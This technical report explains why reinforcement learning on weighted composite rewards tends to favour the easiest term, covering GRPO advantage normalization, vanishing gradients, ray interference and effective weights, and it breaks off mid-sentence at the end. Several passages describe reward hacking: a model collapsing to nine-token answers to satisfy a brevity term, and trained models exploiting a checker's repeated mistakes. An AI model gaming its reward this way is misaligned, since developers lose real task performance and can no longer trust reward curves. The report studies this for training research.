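# Why reinforcement learning favors the easiest term of a weighted composite reward

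## What a composite reward is and what the claim says

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a grader scores each one, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more probable. The grader may be a short program that compares an answer with a known solution, a set of software tests, or a second language model. Developers often want a response to meet several requirements, such as giving a correct answer, putting it inside prescribed tags and staying under a length limit. They usually combine these requirements in a composite reward. The grader scores each requirement separately, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

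Each scored component is a reward term, and the number that the designer writes in front of it is its nominal weight. With k terms the total is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Some composite rewards are simple. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, adds an accuracy term and a format term with equal weight. The format term rewards the model for putting its reasoning between two tags. Other composites are more elaborate. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses eight weights, from 1.50 for the right final answer to 0.10 for valid output tags and 0.05 for a minor check on dependencies. Format gets small weights because a well-formatted answer can be checked but may still be wrong.

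The claim is that the weights in a composite reward do not balance its objectives as they appear to. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) says that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximizes that one "regardless of the assigned weights". *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, describes the extreme case, in which the format score is 1.0 and accuracy is exactly zero, and counts it as the most common complaint in community threads.

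### From a score to an update

A rollout is one response that the model produces during training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and these probabilities together give the probability of a whole rollout. Policy-gradient methods, which nearly all of this work uses, shift the model's parameters to raise or lower each rollout's probability. A number called the advantage determines the size and sign of the shift. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero produces no shift.

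A raw score will not serve as an advantage. As Verma points out, 0.7 may be a triumph on a brutal question or a fumble on an easy one, so the algorithm needs a baseline for comparison. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt, called a group, and compares them with one another. For a group with total rewards R₁ to Rₙ, the advantage of rollout i is

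Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, Rₙ)) / std(R₁, …, Rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at one math question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The full algorithm also limits how far one step can move the model, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Standard GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout and computes it from the total reward alone. If a response earned its reward by closing a tag correctly, the tokens of its faulty arithmetic get the same advantage as the tag's tokens.

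The formula also depends only on differences inside the group. When all the rollouts score the same, every numerator is zero, and the usual convention sets the advantages to zero too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state this convention explicitly in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that this holds however many of the rollouts were wrong. Verma saw the effect while training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems, with eight attempts per problem and a reward for correctness only. Every attempt failed in about 70% of the steps, so those steps logged zero reward and zero loss. Verma had drafted an order to stop the run before noticing that the model was learning steadily in the remaining steps.

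### A grader that pays 0.8 and 0.2

The rest of this report uses an invented example with round numbers. A grader gives a reward of 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for correct format. Before training, 2% of the model's rollouts are correct and 40% are well formatted. These percentages are the base rates of the two terms.

On average, the untrained model earns 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 from correctness and 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08 from format, for a total of 0.096. Five sixths of its reward comes from format, even though format has the smaller weight. If every response became well formatted and correctness stayed at 2%, the average reward would rise to 0.216. A developer who plotted only the total would see it more than double, even though the model had not improved at mathematics.

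Now take a group of four in which one rollout happens to be correct:

| Rollout | Reward | Difference from group mean due to correctness | Difference due to format | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +1.70 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.24 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.73 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.73 |

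Here the weights work as the designer intended. Training reinforces the correct rollout far more strongly than any other and makes the tidy wrong answer slightly less likely.

Such groups are rare, however. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of n rollouts contains both successes and failures on a yes-or-no term as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ, where p is the term's success rate. For groups of eight, this is 15% for correctness and 98% for format. In the other 85% of groups, the 0.8 term contributes essentially nothing because no rollout is correct. Correctness varies more often in larger groups. It varies in 28% of groups with 16 rollouts, the number in *DeepSeek-R1*, and in 73% of groups with 64, the number in *DeepSeekMath*. These figures assume that every prompt is equally hard. If the 2% comes from a few easier prompts while most are almost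 never solved, the percentages are lower.

### Order, share and harm

"The easy term wins" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

One is about which term improves first, which a developer can see by plotting each term separately during training. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) did this for several composites. In all of them, the scores for format and syntax rose quickly and levelled off early, while the score from running the code stayed the smallest and most volatile component. This order alone is not necessarily a problem. A behavior that starts at 40% has less far to go than one that starts at 2%, and the developer loses nothing if correctness improves later.

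An early rise in format compliance also does not prove that the format term caused it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, cites a finding by Hu and colleagues that models rewarded only for accuracy learned the desired format quickly when given a well-designed prompt. A likely reason is that many accuracy checkers read the answer only from a prescribed place, so an accuracy term indirectly rewards correct format.

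It is harder to see on a plot how much of the update each term supplies. Because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, the numerator of the GRPO formula splits exactly into one piece per term, as the two middle columns of the table show. *CompoWorld* (2026) writes out this decomposition for rewards made of many weighted criteria. Ignoring signs, the correctness column adds up to 1.2 and the format column to 0.4, so correctness supplies 75% of the signal in that group, close to its nominal 80%. In a group with no correct rollout, it supplies none. A term's share therefore depends on which groups the model produces as well as on the weights. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales each group differently, so a term's effective weight, the factor that multiplies its differences between responses in the update, can differ from its nominal weight. These calculations cover only the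 advantages, and how far the parameters move also depends on whether the gradients from different rollouts reinforce or cancel each other.

The most important practical question is whether the easy term harms the hard one, leaving it worse off than it would have been without the easy term. Answering this requires a second training run that omits the easy term. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) ran both. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on hard mathematics with one reward for correctness and an equal one for staying under 200 tokens, and measured the share of held-out problems solved within four attempts. That share barely changed, from 0.140 before training to 0.138 after it, but the same model trained on correctness alone reached 0.481. Adding the brevity term eliminated the entire gain, which a comparison with the starting point alone would not have shown.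 It also shrank the model's average response to nine tokens.

The timing of a comparison also matters. In one of the mathematics experiments by Liu and colleagues, correctness fell during roughly the first 100 steps, while the model learned to meet a length limit, and then recovered. A comparison at step 100 would have overstated the damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that rewarding partially correct outputs can impede policy-gradient training, in experiments on three small models. An impeded run might only be slower, which a developer can fix by training longer, but longer training may not fix a run that has settled on nine-token guesses.

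Adding terms to a reward can also improve results. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) combined a learned quality score with BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference text. The translation score rose from 64.48 without BLEU to 67.25 with a BLEU weight of 0.05, then fell to 66.80 at 0.1. BLEU is not as easy to satisfy as a format check, so this result is evidence against the view that added terms generally hurt, more than against the claim that reinforcement learning favors the easiest term.

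### Two quantities that people call variance

People often use variance to explain why easy terms win, but some say the variance of these terms is low and others say it is high. They usually mean different things by "variance."

Grader noise is variation in the score that a grader gives to the same response. A program that looks for a pair of tags has none, but a language model acting as judge may well have some. For this reason, when preparing data for a helpfulness reward, *DeepSeek-R1* queried its judge four times for each pair of responses, shuffled the order of the responses and averaged the verdicts. Programs that check correctness also make mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) brings together research on them. A mistake that the checker repeats every time is a bias rather than noise, and the model being trained can learn to exploit it.

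Within-group spread is the standard deviation of a term's scores across the rollouts of one group. For a yes-or-no term with success rate p, the spread is about √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5. In the example, the spread starts at 0.49 for format and 0.14 for correctness.

Spread and noise have nearly opposite effects. The model learns from spread, and *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) derives, for a simplified version of GRPO, that the gradient is largest when spread is highest. Noise creates score differences between rollouts that don't reflect differences in the responses. The resulting random pushes tend to cancel over many groups, but they slow learning, and they can push the model in an arbitrary direction on a group that should have no effect. At the start of training, an easy term typically has high spread and little noise.

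The easier term loses that advantage as it reaches saturation, when nearly all rollouts earn its maximum and its spread falls toward zero. Once format in the example is at 99% and correctness at 20%, correctness has the larger spread even before weighting, at 0.40 compared with 0.10 for format. The decline is gradual, though. At 99% success, about 8% of groups of eight rollouts still contain at least one that is badly formatted. Wang and colleagues argue that a nearly saturated term can keep substantial influence as long as its scores still vary within groups.

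### Observations that would count against the claim

The claim is testable only if "easy" is defined in advance. Otherwise, whichever term rises first can be called the easy one afterwards. The obvious candidate for a definition is the base rate before training, though it does not always agree with intuition. Liu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format. Before training, the model produced correct format only 4.74% of the time on the test benchmark, against an average accuracy of 17.88%, so format was the harder term by base rate. In the runs where they left out the division by the standard deviation, the correctness reward rose and the model finished with 0% correct format. That result fits the claim about order if base rate defines "easy", but would seem to contradict it if format were assumed to be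 the easy term.

Under that definition, a run in which the term with the clearly lower base rate improved first would count against the claim about order, and several such runs would refute it as a general rule. Measured contributions that tracked each term's nominal weight throughout training would count against the claim about share. Arithmetic already rules this out for groups with no correct rollouts, so the open questions are how common those groups are in real runs and how much a designer gains by changing the weights.

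Evidence against harm would be a pair of runs with the same model, data and training length, one with the easy term and one without, in which the run with the easy term ends at equal or better correctness, preferably over several random seeds. Li and colleagues report a pair that comes close. They gave weight 0.9 to correctness and 0.1 to a deliberately useless term that rewarded negative final answers. Qwen3-4B solved a 0.616 share of problems with this reward, against 0.634 with correctness alone. With the same weights, Qwen3-1.7B solved 0.040, against 0.481. But the extra term does not qualify as easy by base rate, because fewer than 1% of either model's final answers were negative before training, a lower rate than that of correct answers. The Qwen3-4B result is therefore not evidence about easy terms, and base rates would not have predicted the term's takeover on Qwen3-1.7B. Putting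 a minus sign in front of an answer takes no mathematics, even though the untrained models rarely did it, so how often a behavior occurs is only a rough guide to how hard it is to learn.

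## Theory: why an easy term improves first under policy gradients

A policy gradient reinforces behavior that the model already produces. If most rollouts fail a term, training has few successes to reinforce, and the term improves slowly at first even when its weight is large. The simplest model of this effect has one adjustable parameter per term and gives a formula for how fast each term improves.

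### The speed of a pass-or-fail term

Suppose that a term either passes or fails, and that a single number θ, called a logit, sets its success rate through the S-shaped function p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Each term has its own logit, and moving one logit leaves the other terms alone. The term then contributes wp to the expected reward, where w is its nominal weight. Plain gradient ascent moves θ at a speed equal to the slope of that contribution. The slope of the S-curve is p(1 − p), so

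dθ/dt = w · p(1 − p)

The success rate responds to this movement through the same slope, which therefore enters a second time:

dp/dt = p(1 − p) · dθ/dt = w[p(1 − p)]²

In the example with weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for format, format starts at p = 0.4 and initially improves at a rate of 0.2 × 0.24² = 0.0115. Correctness starts at p = 0.02 and initially improves at a rate of 0.8 × 0.0196² = 0.0003. Format therefore improves about 37 times faster at the start, with a quarter of the weight. For the two rates to start equal, correctness would need about 150 times the weight of format, or roughly 0.993 against 0.007.

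These are only starting speeds, and they exaggerate the gap over a whole run. Solving the equation for both terms gives the following course, in arbitrary units of time:

| Time | Format | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 41 | 80% | 5.2% |
| 71 | 89% | 50% |
| 92 | 92% | 92% |

Correctness is almost flat for the first 40 units, then climbs steeply and overtakes format at about 92%. At that point the two success rates are equal, so the term with the larger weight improves faster. The format term never slows correctness in this model. The logits are independent, so the correctness column would be identical if format had zero weight. A flat curve next to a rising one is therefore no evidence that the rising term is slowing the other.

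For small p, the speed is close to wp², and the wait before the climb is roughly proportional to 1/(wp), so doubling either the weight or the base rate roughly halves the wait. The formula is also symmetric around one half, so a format term that starts at 98% moves as slowly as an equally weighted term that starts at 2%. At equal weight, the fastest term is therefore the one closest to 50%, which is the easiest term only when all the base rates are low.

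The square depends on the update rule. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the equation for natural-gradient flow, which corrects for how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities. For a pass-or-fail term, the speed reduces to w · p(1 − p), so the slope enters only once. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also derives updates that add up in log-odds, which is the same as θ here. With the single factor, format starts only 3 times as fast as correctness, and a weight ratio of 12 would equalize them. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes the speeds again. The order in the example stays the same under these variations, but the figure of 37 comes from one idealized model and is not a forecast for a real run.

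### Small spread, small gradient

A language model has no separate logit for correctness. It produces each token from a softmax, a function that turns one logit per possible token into probabilities that sum to one, and all the logits depend on the same parameters. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result for such models. For a prompt x with expected reward V(x),

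‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6Lγ · std(x)^(2/3)

Here ‖∇V(x)‖ is the length of the expected gradient, L is the number of output tokens, γ measures how strongly the parameters can move the logits, and std(x) is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's outputs. If nearly all probable outputs receive the same reward, the gradient is close to zero. The bound does not depend on the mean reward, so the gradient is zero when every output scores 0.2, just as it is when every output is perfect.

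The theorem applies to each term of a composite reward separately, because it holds for any bounded reward and the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. The format term can make the total reward vary widely while the gradient of the correctness term is tiny. A developer who monitored only the size of the total gradient would see nothing wrong. However, the bound is only a loose guide to relative speed. In the example, the bound is 2.3 times smaller for correctness than for format, while the gradient in the one-logit model is 12 times smaller.

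Razin and colleagues also tested whether the problem came only from unlucky sampling. They trained small classifiers to spread their probability over several labels for each input, then changed the rewarded label for some inputs to one outside that set. Because there were so few labels, they could compute the expected gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in reasonable time, whereas supervised training on the rewarded labels reached it quickly. In a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning needs time of at least order 1/std², while supervised learning needs only about ln(1/std). In the example, 1/std² is 51 for correctness and 4 for format.

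The effect also appeared in text generation with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset where many prompts had almost no spread in reward, reinforcement learning alone reached a training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for randomness did not improve on that, but a supervised phase beforehand raised it to 0.54. In a composite reward, too, a higher learning rate scales every contribution to the gradient equally, so the weak ones keep the same share. The same applies to Adam, the usual optimizer, which rescales the batch gradient as a whole rather than prompt by prompt.

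*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a gradient that starts small because the reward variance is low also grows slowly, since the higher derivatives vanish as well. As the initial reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as that variance to the power −1/3. The paper also proved, for a simplified policy with a separate logit for every output, that training can be arbitrarily slower with a reward that ranks all outputs correctly than with one that ranks almost all of them wrongly, if the accurate reward barely separates the outputs that the model is likely to produce. Even a flawless correctness checker therefore trains a model slowly if the model almost never passes it. Because the variance depends on the model's own outputs, the same reward can be easy for one model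 and hard for another. The proofs assume exact gradients, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with them.

*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, derives a convergence bound for GRPO with composite rewards. In this bound, each additional reward component adds variance and slows training, and larger groups compensate. The bound concerns the total reward, so it does not show which component improves first.

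### Ray interference

The argument so far explains only why a hard term improves slowly. The usual reference for a mechanism that makes it worse is *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind paper on why reinforcement learning so often proceeds in steps with long plateaus between them. The paper analyzes an objective made of several components that share parameters.

Their smallest example is a contextual bandit, a task in which the learner sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward. There are two contexts and two actions. Action 1 pays in context 1, and action 2 pays in context 2. J₁ and J₂ are the success rates in the two contexts. Each context has a parameter of its own, and a third, shared parameter makes action 1 more likely in both contexts, which helps J₁ and hurts J₂. Writing a for J₁(1 − J₁) and b for J₂(1 − J₂), the gradients are

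∇J₁ = a · (1, 0, 1) and ∇J₂ = b · (0, 1, −1)

The third entries have opposite signs, so the two components pull the shared parameter in opposite directions. The cosine of the angle between the gradients, which Schaul and colleagues use as their measure of interference, is −1/2 everywhere. Following the sum of the two gradients gives

dJ₁/dt = 2a² − ab = a(2a − b)

dJ₂/dt = 2b² − ab = b(2b − a)

The squared part is the speed formula from above, doubled because two parameters serve each context. The −ab part is the interference. Whenever b is more than twice a, J₁ falls while J₂ rises. Schaul and colleagues call a region where this happens winner-take-all. If training starts near zero performance, with every direction from the origin equally likely, the chance of starting in such a region is about 59%.

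A run that starts there learns context 2 first. As J₂ approaches 1, b goes to zero and the interference ends, but J₁ is now lower than at the start, so its gradient is weak. The run passes close to J₁ = 0, J₂ = 1, a saddle point where the gradient is zero, and total performance hardly changes. When J₁ + J₂ = 1, total performance grows at a rate of 2a². If J₁ has fallen to about 0.7% by then, this rate is about 0.0001, and the whole run takes roughly ten times as long as one that learns both contexts evenly. In larger versions with eight contexts, runs learned the first few components and then mostly learned the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted far longer than the one before.

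Ray interference requires both negative interference between components and a coupling between performance and learning, so that a component with low performance generates little signal. Schaul and colleagues removed each condition in turn. Removing the shared parameter eliminated the winner-take-all regions. Switching to supervised learning left the interference at −1/2 but eliminated the saddle points and plateaus, because a supervised learner receives the right answer even when it would rarely have produced it. Under supervised learning, the factor p(1 − p) in the gradient becomes 1 − p, which is largest when performance is worst. In the one-logit model with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, learning would then start only 1.9 times as fast for format as for correctness, instead of 37 times.

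People who cite this work to explain composite rewards often overlook that its components are contexts. An action taken in context 1 can never earn the reward of context 2, and in the bandit the two contexts push the shared parameter in opposite directions. In a composite reward, correctness and format are scores of the same response, which can earn both. The coupling still applies fully, because on-policy training gets little signal from a term that 2% of rollouts satisfy. But a conflict has to be shown for the particular pair of terms.

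### Learned later or suppressed

Being learned later requires only a difference in base rates that the weights do not offset. Suppression requires more. For a small enough step, the correctness term gets worse only if the total update points against its gradient, which means that

w_c‖g_c‖ < −ρ · w_f‖g_f‖

where g_c and g_f are the gradients of correctness and format and ρ is the cosine between them. If ρ is zero or positive, the hard term cannot fall at first order, however lopsided the speeds. If the lengths of the gradients are proportional to p(1 − p), as in the one-logit model, the starting numbers of the example put the threshold at a cosine of about −0.33. The bandit's −0.5 would be enough to make correctness fall from the first step despite its fourfold weight. Over training the threshold moves. A hard term whose own gradient has become very small can lose ground to a slight conflict.

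The theory closest to composite rewards on a single response comes from Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They consider an idealized update that raises each response's probability according to its total score while staying close to the old model. To first order, a term then rises if its covariance with the total score is positive and falls if it is negative. For correctness in the example, this covariance is

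0.8 × 0.0196 + 0.2 × Cov(correctness, format)

In the worst case, no correct response is well formatted, so the second covariance is −0.008 and the whole expression is 0.014. This is still positive, so correctness rises. By the same algebra, when there are two pass-or-fail terms, the one with the larger weight can never have a negative covariance with the total. If the weights were reversed, so that format counted for 0.8, correctness would fall in the worst case. On this account, giving the hard term the larger weight rules out direct suppression.

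Unlike the idealized update, an ordinary gradient step can make correct responses rarer even when correctness has a positive covariance with the total reward. Suppose that 1% of responses are correct but untidy, 75% are tidy but wrong and 24% are neither, and that each type has its own logit in one softmax. The mean reward is 0.158. The gradient moves each logit by its type's probability times the difference between its reward and the mean, which gives +0.006, +0.032 and −0.038, respectively. The logit of the correct responses rises by less than the probability-weighted average of 0.015, so they become rarer. This happens because tidy wrong answers are 75 times as common and the two types compete for the same probability. The cosine between the gradients of the two reward terms is about −0.32, so the gradients conflict here too.

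*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes the same trap in general form. When a policy has almost settled on an inferior action, softmax policy gradients can at first make the best action less likely. An earlier analysis, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), shows how much the starting probabilities matter. With three actions starting at probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the run came close to the optimum within 100 iterations. With the first two probabilities swapped, it needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape an inferior action.

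Some reward terms cannot be satisfied together. *Studying the Korean Word-Chain Game with RLVR* (2025) trained a model on a game in which each word must begin with the last syllable of the previous one, while an optional rule allows a changed form of that syllable. A word cannot satisfy both rules. When the reward was for the basic rule, all answers followed it and earned the same score, so there was no signal for learning the optional rule. The reward had no separate term for the optional rule, so this is a clearer example of conflicting rules than of one weighted term preventing another from improving.

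Evidence on whether gradients conflict in language models is mixed, and most of it concerns different problems or tasks rather than different reward terms. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the bandit. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one hard mathematics problem together with one easy problem. When the easy problem was unrelated to the hard one, the model progressed on the hard problem far more slowly than when it trained on that problem alone. A closely related easy problem did much less damage. The two easy problems had similar base rates, so the difference must come from how learning one problem affects the other, as the theory of interference requires. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect at scale. As training on about 40,000 mathematics problems went on, updates increasingly lowered the probability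 of correct solutions to problems outside the current batch. Average accuracy rose, but after about 300 steps the model solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than before training.

By contrast, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code, and compared the resulting parameter changes. The cosine similarities between these changes averaged around 0.00001, and training on one task usually left the others intact or improved them. If gradients were that close to perpendicular, training on an easy task would have almost no effect on a hard one. But these changes accumulated over whole runs on different prompts, whereas correctness and format rewards apply to the same tokens, so their gradients are more likely to align or conflict. An average over the network can also hide local conflicts.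 *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that gradient conflicts in mixed-domain training vary greatly in frequency and size between parts of the model.

Lu and Jiang measured terms on the same response, and their results are hard to explain with any first-order account, including their own. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on accuracy, conciseness and clarity together, accuracy rose to about 0.50 and then fell to 0.359, compared with a final 0.535 when they trained on accuracy alone. It fell even though its covariance with the total reward was negative on fewer than 1% of training prompts. They also observed such losses where the gradients did not strongly conflict. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to their covariance law describing only a single small step. The law fit better on an instruction-following task, where helpfulness had a negative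 covariance on 42% of prompts and was the term that failed to improve. The same procedure improved all three terms on Qwen3-1.7B under most of the weighting methods they tried, so an explanation that uses only weights and base rates is incomplete.

### When learning the easy term first is harmless

As an easy term saturates, its p(1 − p) goes to zero, and so does its effect on shared parameters. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that in the limiting case, where an auxiliary reward has become constant, GRPO's advantages equal those from correctness alone.

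Restoring the earlier advantages does not undo the changes the model has already undergone. If the correctness rate is still 2% when format saturates, the designer has lost little. If it has fallen to 1%, the one-logit model takes 135 units of time to reach 50%, instead of 71. A drop that looks negligible on a plot can therefore nearly double the wait, and a term that has disappeared from the samples may not recover at all.

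The early gain in format can also help when format is a prerequisite for the correctness reward, because learning it first is then the efficient order. Suppose that the checker finds an answer only inside the prescribed tags, and that responses with and without the tags are equally likely to contain the right one. If 40% of responses use the tags and measured correctness is 2%, the model actually solves 5% of the problems. Once every response uses the tags, measured correctness is 5%, and by the speed formula it improves almost six times as fast as before.

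*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) develops the more general idea that success on easy problems makes harder ones learnable. It analyzes a small transformer that learns to chain operations and receives a reward only for the final result. When the training data contained problems of many lengths, the short ones became learnable first, and the skill they taught made slightly longer ones solvable. Progress was smooth when difficulty rose in small steps, but large gaps caused long plateaus followed by jumps. Experiments on multiplication with different numbers of digits showed the same pattern. Short problems help because they exercise the skill that longer ones need. Writing a closing tag exercises no arithmetic, so apart from the effect on the checker, this theory gives little reason to expect that early success on format will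 make the mathematics easier.

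## Theory: how group normalization changes the weights

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, preserves the balance between terms within a group but can change the balance between groups.

Write sₖ for the spread of term k within a group and S for the spread of the total reward. Sum-then-normalize, the standard procedure, gives rollout i the advantage

Aᵢ = Σₖ (wₖ / S) · (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ))

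The effective weight of term k is therefore wₖ/S. All terms in a group share the same S, so normalization preserves the ratios between their weights. But S differs between groups, so a term can count for much more in one group than in another.

### Three groups of eight

This example uses weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for format, and three groups of eight rollouts. In the first group, every answer is wrong and four are well formatted, so the rewards are 0.2 and 0. In the second, every answer is well formatted and four are correct, so the rewards are 1.0 and 0.2. In the third, each combination of correctness and formatting occurs twice, so the rewards are 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

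| Group | Total spread S | Correctness's part of the advantage | Format's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, half formatted | 0.10 | 0 | ±1.00 |
| All formatted, half correct | 0.40 | ±1.00 | 0 |
| Both vary evenly | 0.41 | ±0.97 | ±0.24 |

A well-formatted wrong answer in the all-wrong group gets exactly the same advantage as a correct answer in the all-formatted group, so the nominal 4:1 weighting does not hold between these two groups. The ratio still holds within a group where both terms vary, because normalization divides both by the same number. Format's effective weight is 2.0 in the all-wrong group and only 0.49 in the mixed group.

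When only term k varies, S equals wₖsₖ, so wₖ cancels exactly and the term's effective weight is 1/sₖ. Changing the weights to 0.99 and 0.01 would leave the advantages in the all-wrong group at ±1. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, often 0.0001 or less, to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, the format weight would have to fall to 0.0002 to halve the advantages in the all-wrong group.

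*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) proves the same result for agents that earn a large reward for finishing a task and a small one for predicting what they will observe next. In groups where every attempt fails, the coefficient of the prediction reward cancels out of the advantage. The proof requires the prediction term to vary much more than the stabilizing constant and any other small term, which in that setup was a penalty for invalid actions. If the penalty varies much more than the prediction term, it largely determines the advantage instead. The coefficient matters only when the two terms have similar spreads. As Wang raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, with no trend.

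People who have used GRPO with a single pass-or-fail reward may never have noticed this problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with such a reward and groups of eight, dividing by the spread S is within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant. S ranges only from 0.33, when one rollout differs from the rest, to 0.5, when the group splits evenly. It varies more with a composite reward. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, S ranges over a factor of 7.6, from 0.066, when all eight answers are wrong and one is tidy, to 0.5, when four rollouts satisfy both terms and four satisfy neither.

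### How often one term varies alone

At the start of the example, correctness varies in 15% of groups of eight and format in 98%. If the two are independent, about 84% of groups vary only in format. Both terms vary in 15% of groups, and correctness varies alone in 0.3%. Neither varies in the remaining 1.5%, so those groups produce no update.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives every group whose rewards vary a mean squared advantage of 1. The format-only groups therefore account for 85% of the total squared advantage in a batch. Without the division they would account for 37%, because their rewards differ so little.

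The assumption that correctness and format are independent matters very little, because correct answers are so rare. The figure is 83% if every correct answer is also well formatted, as happens when the checker reads answers only from inside the tags, and 84% if none are.

Differences between prompts matter much more. Suppose the model solves 4% of the prompts half of the time and never solves the others. Its overall accuracy is still 2%, but 94% of groups vary only in format. But if the model always used the right format on some prompts and never on the others, no group would vary in format. A developer can check this before training by counting how many groups vary in each term.

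Correctness is constant in many groups sampled from real problem sets. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates from recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect. If an added format term varied within these groups, it alone would determine their advantages. Some training systems follow DAPO and discard groups whose rewards do not vary. A filter that checks the correctness score removes groups in which only the format term varies, but one that checks the total reward keeps them.

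The same thing happens with easy prompts. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) discusses a reward that multiplies a correct answer's score by a factor slightly below one for every token. When all the answers in a group are correct, their rewards differ only slightly, with length. The division turns these small differences into advantages as large as those that separate right answers from wrong ones. Easy prompts can then train the model mainly to be brief, even if the designer wanted brevity only as a tie-breaker.

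Larger groups reduce the problem. The share of format-only groups in the example falls to 72% with 16 rollouts and 27% with 64. Groups sampled for the same prompt also become more alike. With an infinitely large group, S would be the same every time, so dividing by it would only rescale all the updates for that prompt, much as a different learning rate would. Prompts with different base rates would still have different values of S, so the nominal weights may not hold across a whole dataset.

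### How this fits with correlation and covariance

*MO-GRPO* gives the best-known formula for which terms dominate a composite reward. In its first theorem, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between a term and the GRPO advantage, for groups of unlimited size:

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σσᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is a term after weighting, σᵢ is its standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of the term's covariances with the other terms. If the terms are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ, so a term that varies more after weighting correlates more strongly with the advantage. For two such terms with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations would be 0.20 and 0.98.

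At the starting rates of the example, the weighted standard deviations are 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.112 for correctness and 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.098 for format. Their correlations with the composite reward are 0.75 and 0.66. Even in an unlimited group, where nothing cancels, format affects the ranking of responses almost as much as correctness does, because the low base rate of correctness offsets most of its fourfold weight.

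This result comes from adding the terms, not from dividing by the standard deviation. Ichihara and colleagues derive the same correlation for Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. The two correlations must match because dividing every advantage in a group by the same positive number cannot change a correlation. The theorem therefore explains how much each term influences the order of responses within a group, but not how heavily one group is weighted relative to another.

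In a finite group, the formula uses that group's own spreads and covariances, as Ichihara and colleagues note. For the mixed group in the table, it gives correlations of 0.97 for correctness and 0.24 for format. In the all-wrong group, format has a correlation of 1, while the correlation for correctness is undefined because its score is constant. At the start of the example, 85% of groups of eight are all wrong, so the large-group figure of 0.75 for correctness poorly describes what happens in training.

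*CorrGRPO* starts from the denominator instead. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out that the variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. For two terms this is

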